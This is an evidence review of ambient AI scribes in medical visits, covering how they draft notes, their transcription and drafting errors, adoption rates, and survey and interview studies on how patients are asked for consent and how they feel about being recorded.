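# AI scribes in medical visits: evidence on consent and oversight, and its lessons for AI that listens to conversations

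## How an AI scribe turns a medical visit into a note

An ambient AI scribe is software that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note from it. The clinician and patient talk as they normally would, without dictating, and soon after the visit the clinician has a draft to correct and sign. Hospitals buy these tools from specialist companies such as Abridge and Nabla and from Microsoft, which sells DAX Copilot. Since February 2026, they have also bought them from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, according to Healthcare Dive.

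The draft note is the text the scribe produces before a clinician reviews it. The signed note is the version a clinician has approved, and it becomes part of the patient's medical record. An omission is something relevant that somebody said in the visit but is missing from the note. A hallucination is something in the note that nobody said or did in the visit. Both kinds of error can appear in the draft and remain in the signed note.

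### One visit, step by step

Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio tried the AI scribe Abridge with 84 clinicians between June 2024 and February 2025. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes the hospital's procedure, in which a parent gives verbal consent, the child assents, and the clinician starts recording on a personal smartphone.

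The microphone captures only sound. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how the technology works, Kuhn (2026) points out that the recording therefore misses gestures, findings the clinician sees but does not mention, and reasoning the clinician does not say aloud. Only the people in the room could notice that these are missing. Clinicians can capture more by speaking their findings aloud. In one workflow of *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, a test with simulated patients, the physician added the examination details to the recording after the appointment.

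At Akron, the encrypted recording then goes to cloud servers in the United States, and the phone keeps no copy. Speech recognition software converts the sound to text by estimating which words most plausibly match it. Background noise, overlapping voices and unfamiliar accents all make errors more likely. Kuhn also cites research on home-health visits in which transcription was worse for Black patients than for White patients. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which counts every wrong word equally. *Beyond WER* (2026) instead links particular errors, such as a missing "no" or a changed number, to the clinical mistakes that may follow when a language model works from the faulty text. A clinician who opened the transcript might catch such an error, but opening it was optional at Akron.

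Software must also work out who said what, a task engineers call diarization. When it fails, the meaning can be wrong even if every word is transcribed correctly. A clinician's question about chest pain may become the patient's report of chest pain, or a mother's diabetes may become the patient's own. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes a related error, in which a symptom the patient reported is recorded as something the clinician found. These errors read naturally, so the clinician has to remember the conversation to notice them.

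Next, a large language model, a system that generates text by predicting likely continuations, drafts the note from the transcript and a set of formatting instructions. Many products follow the traditional order of subjective report, objective findings, assessment and plan. The model has to select and condense, and may drop a detail or add an unsupported one in the process. Kuhn lists other failures at this stage: the note may record a symptom as present when the patient denied it, present a tentative diagnosis as settled, or keep a statement that the speaker later corrected. Kuhn also warns that the note's fluent prose may discourage the scrutiny needed to catch these errors.

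In one study of AI-drafted notes, most of the missing facts had never been stated during the visit. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, studied 3,000 real primary-care visits at Amazon. They generated draft notes from the transcripts, compared them with reference notes based on the patients' records, and had a language model assign a cause to each missing fact. Of the missing facts, 32.9% existed only in the patient's chart, such as doses and past history, and 32.0% were examination findings and vital signs that nobody had spoken aloud. Another 14.9% were plainly in the transcript, but the drafting model left them out, and 11.2% were implied but never stated. Speech recognition errors accounted for 0.8%.

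By the definition above, about two-thirds of these gaps were not omissions, because nobody had said the missing information. Error counts from studies that score a draft against the finished record are therefore not interchangeable with counts from studies that score it against the conversation. The 0.8% is probably too low, because the auditing model read only the transcript, and words that speech recognition lost completely would look as if nobody had spoken them. The drafts also came from a research prompt, and a commercial product that can read the chart might do better.

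Cohen and colleagues estimated that asking the clinician short questions could fill nearly half of the gaps. When they tested this on these visits, with a simulated clinician answering up to five questions, the share of reference facts in the note rose only from 46.9% to 48.8%.

The clinician then reviews the draft. At Akron the clinician opens the health record and Abridge's web portal, edits the draft, transfers it into the record and signs it when closing the visit. Records and billing specialists audit some notes afterward. The obvious danger is that clinicians will check the draft less than it needs, a tendency called automation bias. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), asked in Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) whether a physician would give the 50th draft full attention after 49 perfect ones. "If I'm human,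 the answer is no," he said. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch in review because the clinician has to remember what is missing. Patients can help, and KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* advises them to read their visit summaries and report mistakes.

Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)* tells patients that the hospital system keeps audio recordings only briefly, routinely deletes them and does not treat them as part of the medical record. At Cleveland Clinic, according to Business Insider's *Cleveland Clinic Doctors Are Embracing Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), recordings are de-identified (stripped of details that point to a person) after about 30 days, and nobody can retrieve them after that. A de-identified recording may still exist, and patients have no practical way to check whether a recording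 has been de-identified or deleted. Deleting a recording protects privacy but removes the best evidence of what people said if somebody later disputes the note. Kuhn notes that any recordings, transcripts or drafts that vendors or hospitals do keep may become relevant in litigation.

### How this differs from dictation and from a human scribe

Clinicians have long dictated notes, first to secretaries and later to speech recognition software. A clinician who dictates has already decided what belongs in the note and how to phrase it, so the typical error is a misheard word. With an ambient scribe, the software chooses what to include and the clinician judges that choice afterward. Wachter thinks something may be lost in this change, because typing a note sometimes reminded the physician of a question they had forgotten to ask.

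AI scribes more closely resemble human scribes, who sit in on the visit and write while the clinician works. Unlike a microphone, a human scribe can watch the examination. Human scribes are also expensive, usually costing tens of thousands of dollars a year plus dozens of hours of training, according to Pelletier and colleagues. Medical Economics found software prices ranging from about $40 to several hundred dollars per clinician per month.

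The rules for human scribes established early on that the treating clinician is responsible for the note. ACEP's *Scribe FAQ*, from the American College of Emergency Physicians, quotes Medicare policy that the scribe need not sign and that the clinician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. Whether scribes could enter orders for tests and drugs was more contentious. The Joint Commission's *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes* says that the commission, which accredits US hospitals, once defined scribes as unlicensed staff and barred them from entering orders. It dropped that definition when nurses and other licensed staff began doing the work. The issue is now returning with AI scribes, since Epic's new one can suggest orders based on the conversation.

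### Why clinics wanted scribes, and how many use them

Clinics bought scribes to reduce paperwork. A clinical note supports the next clinician's care, but it also has to satisfy insurers, auditors, quality programs and sometimes malpractice lawyers. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of nearly two hours of documentation for every hour of direct care. Pelletier and colleagues add that US documentation is four times as long as in peer countries, that about half of clinicians report burnout, and that the electronic record is a frequent complaint. The measured time savings from scribes are mostly modest.

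Adoption has been very fast by hospitals' own count. In a national survey that ran from April to October 2025, 73% of US hospitals reported using ambient documentation, the most common of the 16 uses of AI on the questionnaire (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic's software had adopted these tools as of June 2025. After statistical adjustment, adoption was about 70% among nonprofit hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones, and it was higher where staff had heavier workloads.

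These figures are for institutions, and a hospital can answer yes when only some of its departments have a scribe. The Epic count also includes every hospital whose parent system had installed one or was still installing one. Figures for clinicians are lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, a wider category than scribes alone. That was up from 21% in 2024. Use in individual systems can be far above average. Medical Economics reported that 70% of UCSF physicians were using scribes in 2026.

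Figures from abroad vary just as much. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 14% of 1,003 UK general practitioners said in August 2025 that they used a scribe, and another 39% intended to adopt one soon. In Australia, a November 2025 poll by the general practitioners' college put use at around 40%, according to Howden (2026) in *AI tools for doctors*. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* reports only 18.7% in a survey that asked 1,535 practitioners whether they personally used a scribe for consulting. Much of the difference may come from what each poll counted as use.

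### Three permissions

A patient who agrees to a scribe may be agreeing to three separate things. Recording consent allows the conversation to be recorded. Permission to use AI for the note allows software, usually a vendor's, to process the conversation and write the draft. Permission for secondary use covers anything done with recordings or transcripts beyond writing the note, such as improving the vendor's product. A patient could reasonably grant one and refuse another. For example, they might want a better note but not want a company to train its next model on the visit.

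In practice, clinics often combine these. KFF Health News gives a typical opening, "Are you OK if I use an AI scribe", followed by a few words about taking notes. This mentions AI and implies a recording, but leaves out secondary use. KFF reporter Darius Tahir explains that companies may use visit data to improve their software without telling the patient, and far fewer rules apply once the data are de-identified. Recording laws also vary by state, so a question that is enough in one state may not be enough in another.

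Informed consent is agreement given voluntarily by someone who has been told, and has understood, what matters to the decision. Kuhn's list of what patients may want to know includes whether anyone keeps the audio, who can access it, whether it is used to train models, and whether they can decline without compromising their care. Patients also talk about spouses, parents and housemates during medical visits. Even a fully informed patient cannot consent for these people, who usually have not agreed to have information about them recorded.

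### Two safeguards

To make AI scribes acceptable, hospitals rely on the patient's agreement before the recording starts and the clinician's signature on the finished note. Penn Medicine, for example, promises patients that participation is optional, that they can stop the recording at any time, and that the care team reviews and approves every note before it enters the record.

The signature has legal weight because the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires every entry in a hospital record to be complete and authenticated by the person responsible for the service. Kuhn writes that clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, whatever software drafted them. But a signature does not prove that the clinician read the note. UCSF, for example, has no technical means of ensuring that a physician has read a note before signing it, Medical Economics reported. Similarly, a patient's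 recorded yes does not establish that the patient understood the question. Researchers therefore need to measure whether signatures and consent work as checks.

### What different studies can show

Researchers have studied scribes using different methods, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between their results. In a review that did not aim to be exhaustive, Kuhn tabulates 15 evaluations, of which one is a randomized trial and five used simulated visits.

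| Kind of study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated visits | Errors in the draft, because researchers know exactly what the speakers said | How often errors occur in ordinary clinics, or whether a busy clinician would fix them |
| Notes from real visits | Errors and edits under working conditions | Errors that both clinician and auditor missed, especially where no audio remains |
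| Randomized trials | Whether the scribe caused a change in time or workload | Effects of other products, or effects that take longer than the trial |
| Before-and-after studies, and comparisons of users with non-users | Changes across large numbers of clinicians and visits | Whether the scribe caused them, since users often choose themselves |
| Surveys and interviews | What patients and clinicians think, and what they say they do | What they actually do, or the views of people who did not reply |
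| Lawsuits and public audits | How a particular failure came about, or what an institution had in place | How common the failure is |

Self-selection makes Akron's before-and-after results harder to interpret, because they come largely from clinicians who wanted the tool. In the first 30 days, 13 of 14 volunteers took up the scribe, compared with 34 of 51 clinicians who had not volunteered. The hospital then recruited volunteers for the rest of the pilot.

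## How patients are asked for permission

Clinicians usually ask for permission out loud, in a sentence or two, as the visit begins. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, reviewed what health care organizations had published about their scribes. They found that spoken consent to the clinician was the most common form, ahead of written forms. In their materials, vendors mostly left consent to the hospital.

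In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) report on 16 hours spent observing consultations during a pilot in England's National Health Service. Clinicians typically greeted the patient, asked explicitly whether they could use the scribe, and started recording only if the patient agreed. They switched it off once the patient had left, or paused it while they asked the next patient for permission. Clinicians may ask more carefully when a researcher is in the room.

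Anonymous surveys suggest that many clinicians do not ask patients for permission. Ballantyne, Style and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI scribes in New Zealand primary care consultations*, surveyed general practitioners and other primary care staff in early 2024. Of the scribe users who answered the question on consent, 59% (35 people) said they sought it. In the UK survey *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 63% of 141 users said in August 2025 that they routinely did so. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own conduct, so the true shares may well be lower.

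One UK doctor who did not ask called the software "just a scribing tool" and compared it to using a Dictaphone for referral letters, although a Dictaphone does not record the patient. Another doctor relied on notices around the practice, including on the doors and desks of the consulting rooms. A notice works as a request for permission only if the patient sees it, understands it and speaks up without being prompted. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), an analysis of 74 official documents that bear on scribes, found that calls for transparency were common but guidance on consent was uneven.

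Patients who do get an explanation may hear different things. In New Zealand, some clinicians said the software stored no information, others said the data were encrypted, and one thought the risk was probably similar to using Gmail. Differences between products are unlikely to explain this, since 97% of the respondents with scribe experience had used the same one, Nabla. Only 66% of those who answered had read its terms and conditions before using it.

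### Short and long explanations at NYU Langone

The most detailed evidence on how a clinician's explanation of the scribe affects a patient's answer comes from NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York City. Between March and December 2024, Lawrence and colleagues invited 34 clinicians from an early scribe pilot to join their study, and 18 agreed. The researchers watched the clinicians see patients, including when they introduced the scribe and asked for permission, and interviewed the clinicians immediately afterward. The 18 clinicians had practiced for nearly 19 years on average, and 13 worked in internal medicine or primary care.

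The researchers reached patients separately, through Dscout, a commercial research app. They surveyed 103 NYU Langone patients who said they had encountered a scribe at an outpatient visit. The survey took an hour, paid $30, and covered both the patients' real experiences and hypothetical situations.

Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) agreed to the scribe after considering a brief sample consent script with basic information about the technology. Only 57 (55.3%) agreed after considering a longer script that added details of the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. The paper uses the word "consented" for these choices, but its methods section indicates that they were hypothetical. Actual consent at NYU Langone was a spoken agreement with the clinician at each visit, and patients' answers in the app did not affect whether their visits were recorded.

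The comparison was not randomized either. The same 103 people responded to both scripts, so their reaction to one could have affected their answer to the other. Someone who read the short version first might have taken the longer one as a sign that the first had left out something worrying. The longer script also changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell whether patients objected to the AI, the storage or the company. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot identify causes.

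Still, a net loss of 27 patients out of 103 is large, and it is more striking because everyone in the sample reported having had a real visit with an AI scribe. Most had presumably agreed to one at least once, and people who had always refused would have been unlikely to qualify. The result is decent evidence that some patients who accept a short explanation would hesitate over a fuller one, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many would refuse.

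The patients' other answers help explain the hesitation. About three-quarters (74.8%) were comfortable with their physician using a scribe, yet 59.2% did not want their data shared with the vendor. At least 35 of the 103 patients must have given both answers. Taken literally, those answers are hard to satisfy together, because the vendor's software usually writes the note. Some patients may have objected only to secondary use of their data, which they could not express with a single yes or no. Nearly all of the patients rated how the audio was used, where it went and who could access it as important to their decision.

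Comfort also depended on the topic. For a routine physical examination, 63.1% expected to behave the same with a scribe running. But 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% when discussing sexual health, and 51.5% when discussing illicit activity. More than three-quarters wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. These figures are predictions and may not match what patients would actually say to a doctor. If they are roughly right, a patient could agree to the scribe and then leave out something the doctor needs to know, and neither the note nor the refusal rate would show it.

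Patients also assigned blame differently for medical errors and data breaches. For medical errors linked to the scribe, 64.1% held the physician responsible, 24.3% the vendor and 10.7% the hospital. For data breaches, 76.7% blamed the vendor, 16.5% the hospital and 5.8% the physician. Clinicians accepted that they had the final say over the note but were more inclined to see responsibility as shared with the hospital and the vendor. Most patients, then, expect the doctor's review to catch mistakes and hold the vendor responsible for keeping their data safe, but a short request for permission may not name the vendor.

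The survey's findings may not apply to patients in general because of its sample. It included only English speakers, 81.6% had a college degree or postgraduate education, and nearly half reported household incomes of at least $100,000. The average age was 37, which is young for people who see doctors often. Patients willing to spend an hour in a research app may be more comfortable with technology than most. One NYU physician said that three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, a language the scribe did not support. The survey provides little evidence of how such patients would respond.

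### Why so few patients refuse at Kaiser Permanente

Almost no patients seem to refuse the AI scribe that Kaiser Permanente introduced in Northern California. Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 physicians used it in 2,576,627 visits, and many patients will have had more than one visit. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report by Kaiser's researchers that fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when the organization told them about the scribe in standard ways, such as signs or a verbal explanation.

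Kaiser's public descriptions leave some doubt about what patients were refusing. In its summary of the Northern California rollout, Kaiser says that patients "are informed" that the scribe is in use. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, which covers all eight of its regions, describes something closer to a request, with clinicians seeking the patient's approval before recording. The difference matters for the refusal rate because a patient who is asked directly has to answer, while one who walks past a sign and does nothing is counted as accepting.

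Descriptions of the recording vary too. The AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* reports that Kaiser's scribe transcribes visits but does not record them. Kaiser's own page describes recording the visit and then not keeping the audio. A patient could easily find the first description more reassuring.

The rate is surely low partly because many patients do not mind. Of 118 Kaiser patients surveyed after a visit with a scribe, two-thirds were comfortable with it and 26% were neutral. Nearly half thought their doctor had spent less time looking at the computer. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), a small pilot in palliative medicine, all 21 patients the doctors asked said yes. Of the UK doctors who routinely sought consent, 89% said no more than one patient in ten declined. Several NYU physicians, including one who quoted the usual answer as "Anything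 to help you, Doc," described patients who were glad to help.

But the Kaiser survey also found that 8% of patients felt some discomfort with the scribe. Their doctors had used it, so either these patients had not refused or their refusal had not been followed. The survey was small, so 8% is only about nine people. Even so, the share who felt uneasy was at least 16 times the reported share who refused, which suggests that refusal rates miss a good deal of reluctance.

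Some of those patients may not have known enough to object. The results from the NYU scripts support this possibility, since agreement was lowest when the explanation covered the company and data storage. A waiting-room sign is unlikely to explain either in detail.

Some patients may have found it awkward to refuse. One NYU physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The patient may be in pain or need a prescription, and usually wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Ballantyne and colleagues warn that this imbalance of power can put undue pressure on patients to agree. One NYU patient suggested that reception staff should ask instead, so that the patient "doesn't feel pressured into saying yes". Clinicians saw drawbacks in that too. People often agree to forms without reading them, and one physician thought that asking at any time other than when pressing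 the record button "feels sneaky somehow".

The Kaiser and NYU figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different situations. Kaiser's comes from real visits, in which patients may have known little and may have felt some pressure to agree. NYU's comes from people who had more information, had no doctor in front of them, and lost nothing by saying no. The share of patients who would refuse if they understood the arrangement and felt free to decline is probably higher than Kaiser's 0.5% and lower than the 44.7% who did not agree to NYU's longer script. A hospital could narrow this wide range by randomly assigning patients in real visits to a short or long explanation, or by having someone other than the doctor ask.

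### What clinicians know about the data

Patients can get a fuller explanation only if their clinician is able to give one. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family physicians in and around Toronto in autumn 2024. They shadowed five in the clinic, asked the other twelve to walk through how they used their scribes, and interviewed all 17. Fifteen of the physicians described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a burden on the visit.

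Time was one problem. A physician at a rural walk-in clinic estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit. Another physician recalled patients who agreed to the recording and then kept asking questions about it.

The same walk-in physician did not feel able to answer fully when patients with mental or sexual health concerns asked where the data went and who could see them. Some of the Toronto physicians had received training materials from their clinics, but most had tried one or more products on their own, with varying knowledge of how they worked. At NYU Langone, many clinicians were also unsure how the data were stored. One of them had learned from the product team that the data would be kept for up to a year and that the team would study transcripts to improve the technology. This "didn't make me comfortable", the physician said.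 A patient who hears only a short explanation can't tell whether the clinician has left out such a concern.

Clinicians in Queensland, Australia, sounded much more confident. For *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* (2026), Ryan, Hattingh and colleagues surveyed 97 physiotherapists, social workers, psychologists and other allied health staff at a large public health service in 2025, and interviewed 27. Of the 58 survey respondents who used the scribe, 84.5% agreed that patients' consent was easy to obtain, and 91.4% said they understood how the scribe stored information, though nobody tested what they knew. The health service had introduced the scribe centrally and offered an online training module, which may explain much of the contrast with Toronto.

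The survey also suggests that the clinicians who ask for permission are less worried about privacy than those who don't use the scribe. Among users, 93.1% had no concerns about patient privacy, while 30.8% of those who had not adopted the scribe had concerns about privacy or data security. Clinicians who are enthusiastic about the tool may explain it well but see less reason to dwell on its risks.

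Clinicians who call getting consent "easy" are describing their own experience, which is weak evidence of what patients understand. One Queensland clinician, whose patients encountered the scribe several times in a single visit, reported that they often said "yeah, yeah, yeah, that's fine" before hearing any explanation. Some may have been well informed because they had listened to a colleague's explanation an hour earlier, but others may have been uninformed and merely used to the question. The clinician hears the same words from both, so Ryan and colleagues warn about consent that clinicians assume or patients poorly understand.

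One clinician still felt "quite uncomfortable" asking patients for permission, and some found it burdensome to ask the same patient at every appointment.

### Choosing whom to ask

Clinicians do not ask every patient for permission to use a scribe. Some at NYU Langone relied on a "gut feeling" to identify "the patients who won't like it". A Toronto physician usually did not mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments if the patient had not encountered one before, to avoid adding to the patient's stress. A Queensland clinician whose patients often had delusions about people listening through devices expected to leave the scribe off when a visit concerned those delusions. These clinicians were trying to be considerate, and a patient whose visit is not recorded loses no privacy, unlike one who is recorded without being asked.

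The guesses can still be wrong. Another Queensland clinician, who treated many people with eating disorders, at first used the scribe selectively because these patients might not feel able to speak openly. The scribe turned out not to be a barrier, and the clinician concluded that the worry had been "my own perceived thoughts around it". Patients also miss the scribe's possible benefits, such as more eye contact or a fuller note, when a clinician chooses not to use it with them. Huang and colleagues point out that this could leave some patients with less consistent or complete records than others. Clinicians may also decide against using the scribe because of the software's limits. When a patient with a heavy accent asked an NYU physician whether the scribe would understand him, the physician did not know and did not use it.

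Asking only the patients who seem likely to agree also lowers the refusal rate, even if no patient becomes more willing. Suppose 10 of a clinician's 100 patients would refuse. If the clinician correctly guesses eight of them and leaves the scribe off, only two of the remaining 92 refuse, and the refusal rate falls from 10% to about 2%. This effect may have lowered Kaiser's refusal rate. Use of the scribe there was voluntary, and 63% of the 102 physicians who answered a survey said they used it in every in-person visit. The rest had some choice about when to use it, though possibly they chose for reasons unrelated to consent.

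Researchers rarely see these decisions. In Toronto, the observers left the room whenever the physician decided not to use the scribe, so they knew about those visits only from what physicians said later. The 17 physicians had also volunteered, and 14 of them were satisfied with their scribes. The study included few physicians who had given up on scribes, perhaps because asking patients was too awkward.

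### When patients change their minds

A patient who agrees at the start cannot know everything that will come up. Seven of the 17 Toronto physicians thought the scribe affected what some patients were willing to disclose. One described a patient who had agreed to the scribe and later asked to have it turned off. This physician said such requests usually come from people in a vulnerable and stressful situation who do not want another new thing to think about.

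Another physician had a patient with a very sensitive problem who did not want it recorded, even after the physician promised to delete the recording. The physician thought the patient did not want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him". If that is right, better data security would not have helped, because the patient objected to having a third party in the conversation. Huang and colleagues did not interview patients, so this is the physician's interpretation.

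They conclude that consent is better understood as "an ongoing negotiation" across the visit than as a single agreement. This fits what patients told Lawrence and colleagues. Many wanted a clear way to opt out and asked whether they could withdraw consent later. It also fits NYU patients' expectation that they would censor themselves on certain topics. For example, a patient with a sore knee may not object to a recording until the doctor asks about alcohol.

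To stop the recording partway, a patient has to remember that it is running and be willing to interrupt, which may be harder than declining at the start. The note may then lack whatever was said during the pause, unless the clinician adds it from memory. Clinicians also pause recordings. One New Zealand respondent avoided saying names and dates of birth aloud and paused the recording whenever such details were needed. Ballantyne and colleagues list the legal implications of pausing among the unanswered questions.

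Focus group participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) strongly preferred to learn about the scribe before the visit. This might make it easier for patients to decide whether to allow it, and to change their minds later.

### Relatives and other people in the room

Medical visits often include a spouse, a parent, a carer or an interpreter, and the microphone picks them all up. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians were to confirm consent with the patient and anyone else present before recording. Yet Lawrence and colleagues note that clinicians in the same study varied in how and when they informed patients, and that many were unsure of the requirements. Even a clinician who asks everyone at the start may forget to ask a relative who comes in later.

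Notes are also less reliable when several people are in the room. In the UK survey, 38% of scribe users said that visits with multiple patients or carers produced more errors, the highest share for any kind of visit. Ten of the 17 Toronto physicians described notes containing material that did not belong. In one case, a man who had come with his wife mentioned that her leg hurt too, and the scribe put her complaint in his note. Her health information then ends up in his record unless the physician removes it.

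The scribe also picks up what patients say about relatives who are not there to agree or object. Doctors have always decided how much of this to write down, but a scribe captures the whole remark in its recording or transcript before the doctor decides. Huang and colleagues suggest that the software should flag such mentions so a physician can review them before they enter the patient's record. That would help keep them out of the signed note, but they would remain in the recording or transcript until it was deleted.

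## What patients say about being recorded

Patients who have not encountered an AI scribe tend to be warier of it than patients who have. In surveys about a hypothetical scribe, about half of respondents or fewer welcomed it. In a survey of 2,202 patients who had just had a visit with one, nearly three-quarters wanted it again. Experience with a scribe may change some patients' minds, but no survey described here questioned the same patients before and after a visit. Post-visit surveys also leave out patients who refused the scribe, because they have no recorded visit to rate.

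### Before patients have met a scribe

*Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that UC Davis Health, an academic medical center in Sacramento, California, ran in early 2024, before it introduced a scribe. The center emailed 9,171 adults who had recently had a primary care visit, and 1,893 (21%) completed the survey. Among respondents, 48% expected the technology to have a positive effect on their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected a negative effect.

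The survey described the scribe as a tool like a cell phone that "listens to the conversation and automatically creates notes", which the physician would review. The description did not mention a vendor or data storage. At NYU Langone, agreement was much lower when the explanation covered those subjects, so a fuller description might have drawn a less favorable response at UC Davis too. Leiserowitz and colleagues kept the wording simple so that patients with limited literacy could follow it.

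Patients could also write comments, which the researchers sorted by theme. Of 1,330 coded comments about concerns, 39% were about the accuracy of the notes, 15% about privacy and security, and 13% about being recorded. These are percentages of comments, not of patients. Accuracy was also a common hope. Of 1,567 comments about benefits, 28% were about better notes, and one patient reported often finding errors in the existing visit summaries. The most common hope, at 42%, was for better human contact, with a doctor who could look at the patient instead of the computer.

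Most patients wanted to be told about the scribe before they reached the examination room. About 43% preferred to hear when they made the appointment, 15% when they arrived at the clinic and 32% when they reached the examination room. Patients could choose to be told both in conversation and by email, and 57% chose conversation while 45% chose email.

A smaller English survey found similar caution. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports on questionnaires given to 55 patients in the waiting room of a fracture clinic in Watford. Of the 54 who answered the main questions, 26 said they would be likely to opt in to a scribe, 13 said they would be unlikely to, and 15 were neutral. Only six felt they understood the technology very well. Their average trust in their doctor to use it properly was 3.67 out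 of 5, compared with 3.35 for their trust in the health system to protect their data. Nineteen said a doctor's recommendation would make them more likely to agree, and six said it would make them less likely. The sample was small and drawn from whoever was willing to fill in a form, so the exact percentages mean little.

The most representative survey is also the least favorable to scribes. For Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of these, 38% supported the government's plan to introduce scribes across health care and 37% opposed it. Strong opponents (21%) outnumbered strong supporters (11%). Some opponents may have objected to a government plan rather than to a scribe in their own doctor's office.

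Many of the doubters in the poll seemed open to persuasion, as 69% would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the scribe's output and 63% if they knew how their data would be used. The poll also found that 81% wanted staff to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent. Most people answered without knowing what a visit with a scribe is like. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though some may have had one without knowing.

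### After a visit with a scribe

The survey of 2,202 patients comes from Stanford Health Care in California, which added questions about its scribe to a routine survey that patients received after their visits between May and July 2025. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) report that 70.1% of the patients found the scribe helpful and 73.6% would like the same clinician to use it again. Another 18.9% would not, and the rest did not answer.

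Both questions called the scribe "the secure recording AI tool". Security is one of the things that worry patients, so the word "secure" may have made their answers more favorable. The sample was also unusual, as 59.8% of respondents were 70 or older and 85.6% said they were interested in new technology. Shah and colleagues did not know how many patients had received the survey, so they could not calculate a response rate.

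The 18.9% is 416 people who had just had a visit with a scribe and did not want another. Their answers are much stronger evidence that low refusal rates hide reluctance than those of the nine or so uneasy patients at Kaiser Permanente. At UC Davis, almost exactly the same share expected a negative effect, although the two surveys asked different questions.

The Stanford survey did not ask these patients for their reasons. Some may have objected to the recording, disliked the note, or seen no benefit. Others may have had second thoughts, like the reader who agreed to a scribe, felt "a little freaked out" in hindsight, and wrote to NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026).

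A comparison group helps show whether the scribe made the visit itself better or worse. In *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from patients whose clinicians had used a scribe with ratings from patients whose clinicians had not. The study included 8,120 patients at Emory, a large academic health system in Atlanta. Patients rated the clinician's communication and attention, the time the clinician seemed to spend with them, the overall interaction, their understanding of health information, and the after-visit summary. Only the rating for time differed, with an odds ratio of 1.13 in favor of the scribe. If half of patients gave a good rating without a scribe, about 53% would give one with a scribe.

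Even this small difference may be due to chance. Researchers who test six unrelated ratings have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false positive, and the result only narrowly reached statistical significance (p = 0.033). The clinicians who used the scribe may also have differed from those who didn't. The comparison is fairly good evidence that scribes don't make visits noticeably worse for the average patient. It provides little evidence on whether patients mind being recorded, because none of the six ratings covered that.

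A study in Singapore provides better evidence that doctors pay patients more attention when they use a scribe, as many UC Davis patients had hoped. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers timed how long nine clinicians looked at their patients. Eye contact rose from 69.6% of the visit without the scribe to 77.1% with it. But the clinicians chose which sessions to use it in, and the observers knew when it was running. Surveyors also questioned 39 patients, and 27 thought the doctor had focused on them more. None expressed discomfort with the scribe. However, the surveyors asked their questions aloud in the clinic right after the visit, when patients might be reluctant to criticize.

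The benefit probably depends on how much the doctor typed during visits before adopting a scribe. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) compared visits to 12 general practitioners (GPs) in the Netherlands before and after they adopted a scribe, and found no change in patients' ratings of communication. Almost all of these doctors said they had barely typed during visits before.

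### Who is missing from the surveys

Surveys of people who have just used an AI scribe leave out patients who refused it. Those patients alone are probably too few to overturn the Stanford result. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of patients declined the scribe in a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. If 10% of Stanford's patients had declined, and all of them opposed the scribe, the share wanting it would fall from 73.6% to about 66%.

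The views of people who did not reply are a bigger unknown. At UC Davis, they outnumbered respondents by nearly four to one. Respondents were also older and more often White than the center's patients overall. Among respondents, 87% were over 50 and 69% were White, while among all clinic patients, 45% were 50 or over and 37% were White.

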